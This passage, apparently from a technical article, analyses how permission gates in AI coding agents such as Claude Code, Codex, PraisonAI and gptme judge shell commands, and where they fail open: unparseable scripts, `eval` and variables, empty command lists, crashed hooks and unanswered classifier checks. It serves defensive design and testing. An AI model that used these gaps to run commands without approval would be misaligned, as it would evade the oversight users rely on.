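| Claude Code in Manual mode (Anthropic) | Asks for approval | The documented response is always to ask |
| safe-chains | Returns "Denied" | It always withholds its approval |
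| Codex (OpenAI) | Treats an unsplit script as one `bash` command and applies the rules to it | No allow rule covers that `bash` command |
| PraisonAI | Compares the whole text with the user's patterns | No allow pattern or default covers the text |

In its tests, safe-chains must deny commands with an unmatched quotation mark, a loop with no end or a stray `done`. Since the program is meant to approve safe commands automatically, a denial may just leave the decision to the agent's usual approval process.

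The fallbacks in Codex and PraisonAI are less straightforward. OpenAI describes Codex's treatment of scripts it can't split as conservative, and it usually is, since few users have a rule about `bash`. But an allow rule for `["bash", "-lc"]` would match all of these scripts and let those scripts run outside the sandbox. Codex can propose a rule when it requests approval, and a user might accept such a rule without realising how much it covers. OpenAI advises users to review the suggested prefix carefully.

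PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, normally splits a compound command and checks each part. If the parser fails, it applies the patterns to the whole text as one command, as it did before it had the parser. According to the documentation, the reason for this fallback is to avoid weakening any existing rule. The rules are indeed no weaker than in the older version, but they are still weaker than when parsing succeeds.

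One of PraisonAI's example configurations denies `rm`, the command that deletes files, and allows everything else. The deny rule catches `rm` anywhere in a command that the gate can parse, but only at the start of one that it can't. The fallback is therefore open, because the gate allows any other command it can't parse, even if `rm` appears later in it.

Another example policy denies everything except commands that match `git *`. It also denies text the parser can't read if that text begins with any other program, so the fallback is mostly closed. But the pattern appears to match any text that begins with `git`, including parts the parser couldn't interpret. A strict default therefore isn't enough when an allow pattern is this broad.

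The command `npm test &&` begins with `npm`, so a simple comparison with the allow rule `npm *` would approve it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code treats a chain with nothing after its last `&&` or `||` as unparseable, so the rule doesn't apply.

The general condition is simple to state. Let W(s) be the verdict that the rules and the default give to the whole text s. A fallback that returns W(s) fails closed only if W(s) is never "allow" for text that the gate couldn't parse, and that depends on every rule the user has written. A designer can remove this dependence by using

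max(ask, W(s))

instead, which gives the stricter of the two verdicts. A deny rule that matches the whole text then still applies, but an allow rule can't approve it. This also limits the damage when a deny rule for a single program misses that program inside an unsplit script, because somebody at least has to approve the script.

The drawback is that users can't write a rule to stop permission prompts for a script they run every day, unless the gate makes an exception for rules that match the complete text exactly. This seems reasonable for a script that the user has read, as long as it does the same thing each time.

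### A rule for exact reading

None of these fallbacks helps when the gate misreads a command, because the gate never reaches them. Joshi addresses this problem in card P2 of a catalogue of design decisions for harnesses. Each card states an invariant, a testable condition that should always hold. Under P2, the gate must get approval before running a command unless its strict reading accounts for every character exactly as every shell the harness supports would.

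Requiring the gate to read a command as the shell does is stricter than requiring a parse without errors. If a harness supports Bash, Zsh and plain `sh`, a form qualifies only if all three read it the same way. A short list of understood constructs makes that easier because it leaves fewer places for the shells to differ. A gate that runs the parsed plan itself, as ShellPlan does, needs no comparison with a shell.

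Joshi recommends testing the invariant with tables of near misses. The developer takes every form that the gate approves and inserts unusual characters at each boundary between words, then adds the known oddities of each shell. None of these variants may move from "ask" to "allow". Each newly approved form needs its own table. Such tests can find a disagreement but can't prove that none remains, because they cover only the variants that someone thought to generate.

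The drawback Joshi names is that users get more approval requests for unusual but harmless commands. The paper doesn't measure how many more, so it doesn't show whether the rule is worthwhile for a typical user. The rule also has no effect in a mode that never asks for approval, where only the sandbox and a set of fixed refusals restrict commands that the gate can't parse.

Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, doesn't meet the invariant. Joshi assessed it against a 30-item checklist based on the cards. Eleven items held, 5 went untested and 14 failed, including P2. The paper gives no details of how P2 failed, and a single counterexample was enough to fail an item, so Crewroom may be close to meeting the rule or far from it. The assessment had no second rater, but Joshi had reason to want Crewroom to pass, so the failure is more credible than a pass would have been. It suggests that exact reading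 is difficult even for a developer who has written down the rule and a test for it.

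## Commands that are built while they run

A dynamically constructed command is one whose program or code is fixed only when the shell runs it. In `$EDITOR notes.txt`, for example, a variable takes the place of the program's name. A gate's parser returns a complete tree for this input, with one command of two words and no error marks, but the tree doesn't contain the variable's value.

Checks for parse errors don't catch commands that are built while they run, and a better parser can't help, because the missing information isn't in the text. The gate needs a separate check that searches the parse tree for every place where the shell will insert something or run text as code. How much the gate can then work out depends on how the command is built.

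### Variables and substitutions

In `$EDITOR notes.txt`, the gate can't determine the program or be sure that `notes.txt` will be its only argument. If `EDITOR` holds `code --wait`, the shell splits the value at the space and starts `code` with two arguments, `--wait` and `notes.txt`. If `EDITOR` is empty, the shell tries to run `notes.txt`, because the command name is the first word left after expansion. Quotation marks prevent both cases, because `"$EDITOR"` always expands to exactly one word, but the gate still can't determine which program that word names.

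The text of `echo "Built on $(date)"` names both programs, so the gate can check each separately, and only the words inserted by the command substitution are unknown. The gate can check less when the substitution is in command position. For example, `$(which python3) --version` looks up where Python is installed and then runs whatever path the lookup printed. The gate can check `which`, but not the program that runs afterwards, because its path is unknown until `which` has run.

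### Text that the shell runs as code

The built-in command `eval` joins its arguments with spaces and runs the result as shell code. If the arguments are fixed text, as in `eval 'wc -l notes.txt'`, the gate can parse that text as a separate command, but it must first remove the outer quotation marks exactly as the shell would. For example, in `eval echo '$HOME'`, the single quotes stop the shell from expanding the variable the first time. `eval` receives the text without the quotes, runs `echo $HOME` and prints the user's home directory.

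The text that `eval` runs often isn't fixed in advance. For example, many developers start a session with `eval "$(ssh-agent -s)"`. `ssh-agent` holds login keys in the background and prints shell commands that let other programs connect to it, and `eval` runs those commands. The gate can determine that `ssh-agent` will start, but not what it will print. Jeannerod and colleagues explain in their study of Debian scripts that the command is constructed as the script executes, so a parser can't determine it in advance.

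`bash -c` also runs a string as code, but in a new shell. If the string is fixed, as in `bash -c 'git status && npm test'`, a gate can parse it and apply its rules to both commands inside. OpenAI documents doing this for `bash -c`, `bash -lc` and the equivalents for `sh` and `zsh`, and *CARE* also unwraps `sh -c` before parsing. The string can contain another `bash -c`, with its own layer of quoting, so the gate needs a maximum depth. Two or three layers would probably cover most legitimate uses, and each further layer adds another chance of misreading the quoting. The gate should withhold permission beyond the limit, as it does for a command that is too long to parse.

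When the string contains a variable, as in `bash -c "wc -l $file"`, the outer shell inserts the value before the inner shell parses the string, so the value becomes part of the code. If the file is called `my notes.txt`, `wc` tries to count lines in two files, `my` and `notes.txt`. Any shell operators in the value would also take effect. The gate therefore can't treat this as a `wc` command with one unknown argument.

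There is a safer way to write the same thing:

```
bash -c 'wc -l "$1"' bash "$file"
```

Here the code is fixed text in single quotes, so the gate can parse it. The inner shell receives the file name as data, which leaves only one argument of a known program unknown.

Other interpreters accept code in the same way. `python3 -c 'print(2 + 2)'` contains its entire program, but the gate's shell parser can't parse Python. A gate could include a Python parser, but it would face similar problems, since Python can also build code from strings. Joshi lists inline interpreter code among the forms that run more than their text shows, and under Joshi's rule the gate asks for permission without trying to parse it.

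Piping text into an interpreter is easy to overlook because it needs no special notation. `sed 's/^/echo /' names.txt | sh` puts `echo` in front of every line of `names.txt` and runs the result in a shell. A gate that splits the pipeline gets a `sed` command and the single word `sh`, neither of which contains a variable or a substitution, although the code comes from the file. A gate that searches only for `$` and backticks would miss this, so it also needs a rule for interpreters that read their program from their input.

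The gate can recover the code if the input is a here-document whose end marker is quoted, because the shell passes that text on unchanged. Without the quotation marks, the shell first expands variables in the text.

`source ./env.sh`, which some shells write as `. ./env.sh`, runs the lines of a file in the current shell. The path is in the command, so the gate could parse the file, but the file may change before the shell reads it. An earlier part of the same command may even change it. The file can also alter the meaning of later commands. For example, `source .venv/bin/activate && pytest` is a routine way to run a Python project's tests. The activation script changes `PATH`, so `pytest` then refers to a different program from the one the gate would have found.

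*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, which simulates shell scripts to find bugs before anyone runs them. SaSh has much more time than a gate but about the same limit, since it handles `eval` and `.` only when it can determine the whole argument.

### Programs that run their arguments

`timeout 30 npm test` contains the inner command, `npm test`, in plain text. To find it, the gate needs a rule that `timeout` takes a duration and then a command. Each wrapper like `timeout` has its own options, so the gate needs a separate rule for each wrapper.

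According to Anthropic, the only wrappers Claude Code strips are `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, a few shell built-ins, and `xargs` when it has no options. `xargs` runs a command with arguments taken from its input. An allow rule for `grep` covers `xargs grep pattern` but not `xargs -n1 grep pattern`, where `-n1` passes one argument at a time. The second command is no more dangerous, but Claude Code doesn't interpret the options of `xargs`, so it treats the command as an `xargs` command and the `grep` rule doesn't apply.

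Other wrappers are not on the list. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a general rule such as `watch *` can't approve commands that begin with `watch`, which repeats a command at intervals. The same applies to `setsid`, `ionice` and `flock`, and to `find` with an action that runs commands or deletes files. A rule can approve one of these commands only if it contains the complete command. Even then, the rule fails if the command contains a `*`, because Claude Code treats the `*` in the rule as a wildcard.

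Permission rules are more permissive for tools that run commands inside a project's development environment, such as `devbox run`. A rule for `devbox run *` covers whatever follows `run`, including a command that deletes files. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. This makes the user responsible, and the user may not realise that `*` here stands for any program. The treatment of `watch` is the better model for a fail-closed design.

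### Tracing a variable to a constant

Sometimes the value of a variable is in the text after all. Suppose an agent requests this:

```
tool=wc
if test -f notes.md; then file=notes.md; else file=README.md; fi
$tool -l "$file"
```

The last line runs `wc` on `notes.md` or `README.md`, depending on which exists. The gate can't determine which, but it only has to check two possible commands, `wc -l notes.md` and `wc -l README.md`. If the rules allow both, it can allow the line.

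*Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts* (Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) describes a tool that does a simpler version of this. It carries a constant into both branches of an `if`. When the branches give a variable different values, it uses each value within its own branch and treats the variable as unknown afterwards. SaSh instead follows both branches and merges the results where it can.

Tracing is only safe under several assumptions:

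- The assignment takes effect in the shell that later uses the variable. An assignment inside parentheses or a pipeline may disappear when that part ends.
- It always runs before the use. In `test -f notes.md && file=notes.md`, it runs only if the file exists.
- Nothing changes the variable in between. An `eval`, a sourced file, a function call or a `read` could all do so.
- The value remains one word. Without quotation marks, the shell splits it at the characters in `IFS` and expands any wildcards in it.
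- The resulting name has its usual meaning. An earlier command may have defined a function called `wc` or changed `PATH`.

Tracing a variable's value is harder than it seems. Jeannerod and Treinen ask their audience what a script prints if it runs `x=1`, then `x=2 foo`, then `echo $x`. If `foo` is an ordinary program, the script prints 1, because `x=2` applies only to that program. If `foo` is a function, it can set `x` to something else, and some built-in commands leave `x` set to 2 after they finish. The gate therefore has to know what `foo` is before it can trace `x`.

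A command may also use variables that it never assigns, such as `HOME`. The gate could look up the value in its own environment, but the shell may have a different value. For example, the `-l` in `bash -lc` makes Bash read the user's login files first, and those files can set any variable.

The share of variables that are constant gives some idea of how often tracing would succeed. Jeannerod and colleagues counted a variable as constant if the script assigned it once, outside any loop or conditional. By their counts, 1,295 of 2,841 variables were constant, or about 46%, although the paper gives the share as 33%. The share for agents' commands could be quite different, since an agent that writes a constant into a variable and uses it once could have written the constant directly.

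Partial knowledge of a string can be enough when its exact value can't be determined. SaSh tracks three facts about an unknown string: how it begins, how it ends and how many words it can become. For `wc -l src/"$name"`, a gate could establish that the last argument is a single word beginning with `src/`. That word can't be an option, since options begin with a hyphen. But `name` could contain `..` and lead out of the directory, so the gate couldn't assume that the file is under `src`.

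### Unknown arguments to a known program

When the gate knows the program but not its arguments, it has far fewer readings to check than for `$EDITOR notes.txt`. If p is the program and A is the set of argument lists it might receive, the gate may allow the command only if

V(p, a) = allow for every a in A.

This requirement is usually easy to satisfy for `ls`, because no option makes `ls` change a file. For other programs, a single argument can determine whether they change a file, and the shell can supply that argument even if nobody typed it.

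A wildcard can turn a file name into an option. Suppose a directory contains `notes.txt` and a file named `-l`. The shell turns `ls *` into `ls -l notes.txt`. Nothing in that command marks `-l` as a file name, so `ls` treats it as an option and prints a detailed listing. This is harmless with `ls`, but `find` has options that delete files or start other programs.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code allows unquoted wildcards in commands from its read-only set if all the command's options only read, so `ls *.ts` and `wc -l src/*.py` run without a permission prompt. In Manual mode, it asks for permission if an unquoted wildcard appears with `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git`, because the wildcard could expand to an option like `-delete`. This rule is stricter than necessary for patterns such as `src/*.py`, because every match begins with `src/` and therefore can't be an option for any program.

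SaSh makes the opposite assumption, that options are always literal and only the remaining arguments are unknown. This is sensible in a tool for finding accidental bugs, since people rarely give files names that begin with a hyphen. A gate can't rely on it, because the agent may be working in a project where a stranger chose the file names.

An ordinary argument can also make a command dangerous. In 2015 an updater for Steam, a games platform, stored the path of its own directory in a variable and later deleted everything under that path. When the lookup failed, the variable was empty, so the path became the top of the file system and the script deleted everything the user had permission to delete. The text of the `rm` command was the same whether or not the lookup failed. Lazarek and colleagues use this bug as their main example, and SaSh finds it in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds.

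A command that only reads can still do harm, because the agent's model receives the output. `echo "$TOKEN"` changes nothing on the machine, but it copies the value of `TOKEN` into the conversation. Anthropic applies this reasoning to `ps`, which lists running programs. Claude Code normally runs `ps` without asking, but in Manual mode it asks first when an argument could make `ps` print environment variables.

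### What no checker can decide

Some of these limits are permanent. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what programs do, not how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No gate can correctly sort all possible arguments of `eval` into those that delete files and those that don't. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program deletes a file. For any program P, one could write a new program that simulates P without affecting real files and then deletes `notes.txt`. The new program deletes a file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Shell code can express any computation, so the same limit applies to the arguments of `eval`.

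Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but some dynamic commands can still be checked correctly. For example, `eval 'git status'` is as easy to check as `git status`. The theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that may abstain, so a gate can avoid false allows by allowing only commands it has established are safe and asking about the rest. How often it must ask depends on the commands and on how much work the designer puts in, and the theorem gives no estimate of this.

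So far, researchers have made such guarantees only for small languages. *SEA* (2017) analyses programs that build strings and run them as code. It represents all the strings a variable might hold as a finite automaton, a compact description of a possibly infinite set, and works out what running them could do. The method is sound, meaning that it accounts for everything the program could do, but the paper describes it as a proof of concept for a language without procedure calls or objects.

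SaSh handles real shell scripts but gives up that guarantee. It found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 programs and raised no false alarms about those bugs in the corrected versions. To do this, it generally assumes that commands succeed, and it treats a program it has no description of as having no effect. A gate that did the same would fail open for every unfamiliar program. SaSh's results show that a program can extract a great deal of information from shell text, but not that a gate could safely allow whatever SaSh doesn't warn about.

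A gate could also wait and check each command after expansion, just before it starts, when the real program and arguments are known. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues used similar timing in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* to speed up scripts by running parts of them at the same time. They found that variables and substitutions often depend on the current state of the shell and the files, so their compiler alternates with the running script. But with a gate that works this way, earlier commands would already have run, so a refusal could leave a job half done.

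### Whether suspicion punishes ordinary scripting

A reasonable objection is that `eval` and variables are normal parts of the shell, so a gate that distrusts them will mostly interfere with legitimate work. *Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on this. It counts how many files use each feature in 1,352,768 Bash scripts from GitHub and in a separate set of 14,387 from the 1,000 most popular shell projects.

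Variables were the most common feature in both sets, and command substitution was second, ahead of `if`, which appears in 70% of the files in the larger set. A gate that prompted the user about every `$` would do so for most scripts, so the objection is right for these features.

It is much weaker for `eval`, which appears in 9.2% of Dong and colleagues' larger set and 4.2% of the popular one. Jeannerod and colleagues found it in only 30 of 31,521 Debian scripts, or about one in a thousand. Sourcing other files is more common. `source` appears in 18.1% of the larger set, and 2,900 of the Debian scripts use the dot form (`.`).

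Both studies counted whole files that people wrote to keep, whereas an agent mostly writes short commands to run once. A long file is more likely to contain an `eval` than a single line is. The legitimate uses of `eval` also seem to belong mostly in files. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) notes that testing frameworks use it, and that some kinds of indirection are impossible without it. For example, `~$name` doesn't give the home directory of the user called `$name`, because the shell processes the `~` before it inserts the variable. An agent that needs this directory can usually write the user's actual name in the command. When a test framework uses `eval` internally, the agent's command is `npm test`, so the `eval` never reaches the gate.

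The objection therefore applies to treating all expansion alike, but not to caution about `eval` with unknown text. *CARE* also distinguishes between kinds of risky structure, giving each its own severity between 0 and 1. The most severe structure in a command determines the structural part of its risk score.

### A decision table

The following verdicts apply the exact rule to each form. "Withhold" means ask or deny.

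| Form | What the gate can determine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `eval` or `bash -c` with fixed text: `bash -c 'git status'` | All the code | Parse the text again, up to a set depth, and apply the rules |
| The same with an expansion in the code: `bash -c "wc -l $file"` | Part of the code | Withhold, unless tracing gives the value |
| Variable or substitution in command position: `$EDITOR notes.txt` | Some of the arguments | Withhold, unless tracing gives every possible value and the rules allow them all |
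| Substitution as an argument: `echo "Built on $(date)"` | Both programs, but not the inserted text | Allow if the rules permit `date`, and `echo` with any text |
| Wildcard or variable as an argument: `ls *` | The program and perhaps part of the arguments | Allow only if the rules permit the program with every argument it might receive |
| Sourced file: `source ./env.sh` | The path | Withhold |
| Text piped into an interpreter such as `sh` | The interpreter | Withhold, unless the text is fixed and the gate can parse it |
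| Code in another language: `python3 -c 'print(2 + 2)'` | The text, but not its meaning | Withhold, unless a rule matches the complete command |
| Wrapper: `timeout 30 npm test` | The inner command, if the gate understands the wrapper's options | Apply the rules to the inner command, otherwise withhold |

Codex, Claude Code and the code editor Zed, which has a built-in agent, each draw the line in a different place:

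| | Codex | Claude Code in Manual mode | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcards | Doesn't split the script, so a rule for the program doesn't apply | Runs `ls *.ts`, but asks if `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` has an unquoted wildcard | Doesn't name them among the forms it refuses |
| Variables and substitutions | Doesn't split the script | Matches rules against the text, not a variable's value; ask and deny rules also cover commands inside substitutions | Denies the command, unless the user's settings allow everything |
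| Wrappers | Compares the first words, so `timeout 30 npm test` needs a rule that begins with `timeout` | Strips a fixed list and matches the inner command | Compares the user's patterns with the command text |

Codex has the simplest rule, which doesn't require tracing variables or knowing which options a program has, but it treats `ls *.md` as no safer than `$EDITOR notes.txt`. This drawback is moderate, since a command that matches no rule may still be able to run inside the sandbox. Claude Code prompts the user less often about wildcards, but Anthropic has to keep an accurate list of which programs have dangerous options. If Anthropic overlooked one, the gate would fail open for that program.

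Zed is the strictest about variables. It refuses even `echo $HOME`, which the decision table would allow if the rules permit `echo` with any text. The refusal message includes an instruction for the agent to write out the variable's value and try again.

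## Empty input and checks that return no answer

Some inputs, unlike `$EDITOR notes.txt`, have no word in command position, so the gate's list of commands is empty. In other cases the check crashes, times out or gets a reply it can't read. In all these cases the gate has found no reason to allow the command, but its code can easily treat the lack of an objection as permission.

### The empty-list trap

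Leaving deny rules aside, a simple gate extracts the commands from the text and allows the text if the rules allow every command:

```
commands = extract(text)
if all(allowed(c) for c in commands):
    return ALLOW
return ASK
```

For `git status && rm notes.txt`, the list contains two commands, and if no rule allows the second, the gate prompts the user for approval. If the list is empty, the gate returns ALLOW because the list contains no disallowed command, which makes "every command in the list is allowed" vacuously true.

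A gate that takes the strictest verdict over the parts of a command, max(V(c₁), …, V(cₙ)), has the same problem. Programmers usually compute a maximum with a loop that starts at the lowest value and raises it when an item is higher. The lowest verdict is "allow", so with n = 0 the loop never runs and the result is "allow". Starting at "ask" wouldn't help, because the gate could then never allow anything. The code needs a separate test for the empty case:

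```
parts = split(text)
if len(parts) == 0:
    return ASK
for part in parts:
    command = recognise(part)
    if command is None or not allowed(command):
        return ASK
return ALLOW
```

This version allows the text only if it has at least one part and every part is a recognised command. Checking every part matters because an extractor may drop the parts it can't name. For example, `git status; mode=fast` has two parts but only one program, so a list of program names would contain just `git`. A gate that only checked that the list wasn't empty would never examine `mode=fast`.

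### Inputs without a command name

Several kinds of input contain no command name, and their effects differ:

| Input | Effect |
|---|---|
| An empty string | None |
| Spaces | None |
| `# run the tests later` | None, because the shell ignores comments |
| `mode=fast` | Sets a variable in the current shell |
| `today=$(date)` | Runs `date` and stores its output |
| `> notes.txt` | Empties `notes.txt`, or creates it if it doesn't exist |

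"No command found" therefore doesn't mean that nothing will happen. The last input could destroy a day's work without starting a program.

A variable assignment lasts only for the current tool call if the harness starts a new shell for each call. If the harness keeps one shell open, the variable remains, so a new `PATH` would also affect later tool calls.

Putting a harmless program before a redirect doesn't change what the redirect does to a file. In *Allowlist should not extend to redirects*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reported that commands on the allowlist could change files this way without the usual confirmation. Cursor called this "a clear security issue" and agreed that an `echo` with its output redirected to a file should count as a file edit. A gate should check redirects separately, whether or not a program name precedes them.

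The first three inputs do nothing, so a gate could safely allow them, but there is little to gain. It can instead return an error to the model without prompting the user. Agents may put a comment above a real command, so the gate should skip the comment and check the rest.

### GitHub's rule for an empty result

Version 1.1.0 of GitHub's draft specification, from July 2026, has an explicit rule for empty lists. Its extractor splits the text into segments at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks, then looks for a command name in each. It returns null, meaning "no result", if a segment is blank or begins with a redirect or certain keywords. It removes variable assignments from the start of a segment, so a segment with only an assignment also has no command name. If no segment has a command name, the final list is empty.

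Some commands that give an empty list do start programs. `time npm test` runs the tests and reports how long they took, but the specification treats `time` as a keyword, so the result is null. Comments start no programs, but the specification has no special case for them, so `# run the tests later` gives the name `#`. No sensible rule allows a program called `#`, so the gate would deny a harmless comment.

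When the list is empty, the specification requires the program that uses it to deny the command by default, unless a user's rule contains a space and matches the command's complete text. A user could therefore allow exactly `time npm test`, which is reasonable because the rule shows the whole command.

GitHub also describes three ways to misuse the parser:

- Running a command just because the parser found a name in it.
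- Running a command because the parser found no name.
- Skipping the allowlist check when the text contains a single command and no operators.

Each treats a fact about the text's grammar as permission. `rm notes.txt` is grammatically as simple as `git status`.

The specification's minimum set of 15 tests covers only the parser. One test checks that blank input gives an empty list, but none checks that the gate then denies the command. GitHub separately requires tests of the gate's response. These matter more, because an empty list does no harm until a program acts on it.

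Codex guards against the problem at an earlier step. The commit log by McKinney, Hurd and Bolin (2026) records a February 2026 change that ensures Codex never passes an empty list of commands to ExecPolicy, its policy engine. According to its description, the case should "rarely, if ever" occur, and the change consists almost entirely of tests. The tests are still useful because a later change to the parser could make empty lists common, even if nobody edits the policy engine. A designer could also make the engine refuse empty lists, which would protect any other program that calls it.

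### When approving unreadable arguments is safe

The coding agent AtomCode does the opposite of what GitHub requires, and there is a good case for this. The model sends the arguments of a tool call as JSON, and if the gate in AtomCode's *bash.rs* can't decode them, it approves the call. A comment in the code gives the example of a weak model that sends `{}`, with no command. According to the comment, such a call can't do damage because the executor rejects it before any shell starts. Asking the user would only show them the prompt `Bash()`, with nothing to inspect.

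The code supports this, because the executor decodes the same text with the same function into the same data type, and returns an error if decoding fails. AtomCode runs one program first, a fixed `git status` that records which files have changed, but this command contains nothing from the model's arguments.

AtomCode's exception therefore satisfies the exact rule. The gate can't determine what the model meant, but its developers know that no shell will start. Let G be the set of argument texts that the gate can decode, and E the set that the executor can decode. Approving everything outside G is safe as long as

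E ⊆ G,

meaning that the gate can decode everything the executor can. With one shared decoder, E = G.

A later change to the executor could make it unsafe for the gate to approve calls it can't decode. If a developer changed only the executor to accept `cmd` as another name for `command`, the gate would fail to decode `{"cmd": "npm test"}` and approve the call, and the executor would then run the command. The gate's own tests would still pass. AtomCode already accepts a time limit written as text, such as `"60.0"`, because weak models often put numbers in quotation marks. This is safe because the gate and the executor share the decoder that accepts it. Making only the gate more tolerant would also be harmless, since it would check some calls that the executor later rejects.

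A safer design decodes the arguments once and passes the result to both the gate and the executor. If decoding fails, the harness returns the error to the model without calling either one. The user still doesn't see an empty permission prompt, and safety no longer depends on the gate and the executor decoding arguments the same way.

The argument for approving undecodable calls doesn't extend to other failures. AtomCode also checks the file paths in a command, which requires knowing the current directory. If the gate can't read the current directory at that point, it skips the path check and keeps its earlier verdict, which may be approval. The command can then run because its arguments are valid.

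### Errors in permission code

*Fail-Closed* (Bob, 2026) describes a similar fault in gptme, an agent that can ask the user's code editor for permission before it runs a tool. Three parts of the code caught any exception during this request, logged a warning and allowed the action. The exception could be a timeout, a malformed reply or a dropped connection. The agent therefore gained unrestricted access if the editor stopped responding.

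The fix, which Bob identifies as number 1750 in gptme's repository, denies the action instead. It also renames a test from `test_permission_request_exception_auto_allows` to `test_permission_request_exception_denies`. The old test passed only if the code behaved unsafely, so correcting the code would have made it fail.

Denying on every error could make the agent unreliable. Bob argues that if the permission system fails often enough for this to matter, the developers should fix it. This is convincing for persistent failures, but for brief ones the gate can repeat the request once or twice before it denies the action.

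gptme still allows everything when the user hasn't connected a permission client at all. This keeps older setups working, but the code must distinguish a client that has disappeared from one that never existed. If it simply cleared the connection after an error, the next tool call would look like one from a session without a client, and gptme would allow it.

The gate should allow a command only if the check has returned an explicit "allow", within its time limit, for that exact command under the current settings. It should treat an exception, a missing value or an unfamiliar word as no answer.

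### Hooks that crash or never start

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Claude Code user's own hook fails open by default if it crashes, times out or can't start. Claude Code then applies its normal permission rules, so it still asks for approval where they require it but runs a command that an allow rule covers. A typo in the script's path is enough to disable the check.

It is also easy to use the wrong exit code. Unix programs conventionally report failure with code 1, but a hook that exits with 1 instead of 2 doesn't stop the command unless it also prints a decision to deny it. A hook that hangs times out after ten minutes by default, and the command then continues through the normal rules.

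Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has let users set `onFailure` to `"block"` for hooks that run a command or call a web address. It then blocks the tool call if the hook can't start, times out, returns invalid JSON or exits with a code other than 0 or 2. For a web address, a failed connection or an error status also counts as a failure. The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background.

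If `onFailure` isn't set, the result of a failed hook can depend on the computer. On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a failed hook can block the tool call by default. If the user later installs Git for Windows, the same hook may start to fail open. Anyone who relies on a hook to enforce a policy should therefore set `onFailure` explicitly.

Even that setting can't catch a hook that fails but reports success. One of Anthropic's example scripts uses a program called `jq` to extract the command, then searches it for `rm -rf`. If `jq` is missing, the script searches an empty string, finds nothing and exits with 0, the code for no objection. This is another form of the empty-list trap. Anthropic tells users to install `jq` first, but the script could also exit with 2 whenever it fails to extract a command.

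Claude Code fails closed when it decides whether a hook applies. A user can limit a hook to certain commands, such as `git push`. If Claude Code can't tell which commands the shell text will run, it runs the hook anyway. But Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for strict limits.

### A model reviewer that gives no verdict

In auto mode, Claude Code uses a second model, the classifier, to review actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code denies the action if the classifier's reply doesn't parse or if a separate safety check refuses the request to the classifier. In *CARE*, an unreadable reply from the model judge also counts as a denial.

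One reason to treat the classifier more strictly than a hook is that it replaces the person who would otherwise answer the permission prompt. When a hook fails, the normal permission rules still apply. If Claude Code ignored a classifier failure, the command might run with no other check.

Failing closed can still hide a fault. Anthropic says the user gets no notification of these denials. Auto mode normally pauses and asks the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, but denials caused by the separate safety check don't count. A persistent fault in that check could therefore stop a lot of work without auto mode asking the user. A newer list of messages from Anthropic includes one saying that auto mode is unavailable after ten server responses without a verdict, which at least makes such a fault visible.

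The right response also depends on the cause. An older version of Anthropic's *Error reference* distinguishes three cases:

- If the classifier is overloaded, the agent should wait briefly and try again.
- If its reply is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action, and another attempt usually succeeds.
- If the conversation is too long for the classifier to process, Claude Code asks the user. In an unattended run it stops, because the conversation will only get longer and another attempt can't succeed.

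Anthropic's newest version adds that the cause may be on the user's side, such as a cloud account without access to the classifier model. Retrying can't fix that either, so the error message should state the cause.

When the user changes the permission mode while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have required that check. It then asks the user whether to allow the action, or denies it if the new mode never prompts the user.

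### Testing by forcing the fault

These faults are rare in normal use, so developers need to cause them deliberately to test the gate. A good test command is a harmless one that the gate would normally allow, such as `touch ran.txt` with an allow rule, which creates the file if it doesn't exist. If the command needed approval anyway, developers couldn't tell from a prompt how the gate handles the fault.

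The developer first runs the command with a working check to confirm that it creates the file. They then delete the file, force the fault and repeat the request. The test passes only if the file is still missing. Looking for the file also catches a harness that records a refusal but runs the command anyway.

| Fault | How to force it | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| No command name | Request `> scratch.txt` in a temporary directory where that file contains text | The text is still there |
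| Undecodable arguments | Send `{}` to the gate and the executor | No shell starts |
| Exception | Replace the check with a function that always raises an error | `ran.txt` is missing |
| Missing hook | Configure a path to a script that doesn't exist | `ran.txt` is missing |
| Timeout | Use a hook that waits longer than its time limit | `ran.txt` is missing |
| Lost permission client | Stop the client while the agent is running | `ran.txt` is missing |
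| Reviewer without a verdict | Replace the model with a program that returns an error, an empty reply or unrelated text | `ran.txt` is missing |

Anthropic recommends testing `onFailure` by pointing the hook to a missing script and asking Claude Code to run `ls`. If `onFailure` is set to `"block"`, Claude Code refuses to run `ls` and reports that the hook failed. Without the setting, `ls` runs.

Bob suggests stopping the permission server during a run, and searching the source code for exception handlers that return true and the logging for phrases such as "auto-allow". The search can reveal a fail-open path that nobody thought to test.

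## Commands that parse cleanly but hide what they do

`npm test`, `make` and `python3 setup.py` are easy to parse, but even a perfectly accurate parser can't determine what they do, because their effects depend on files the gate doesn't read. `npm test` runs the test script named in the project's `package.json`, `make` follows the build instructions in a Makefile, and `python3 setup.py` runs the Python code in `setup.py`.

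Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the output of an earlier build and then rebuilds the project. In one workspace, the Makefile's `clean` section deletes only `build/`. In another, it deletes the source code and git history. A gate that checks only the text of the command has to give the same verdict in both workspaces.

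### The objection from consistency

Opaque programs raise the hardest objection to failing closed. A gate withholds permission for `$EDITOR notes.txt` because it can't determine what will run, but it can't determine what `npm test` will run either. If that uncertainty is a reason to ask the user, the gate should ask about both commands. Otherwise, it has no grounds for stopping `$EDITOR notes.txt`, which almost always just opens a text editor.

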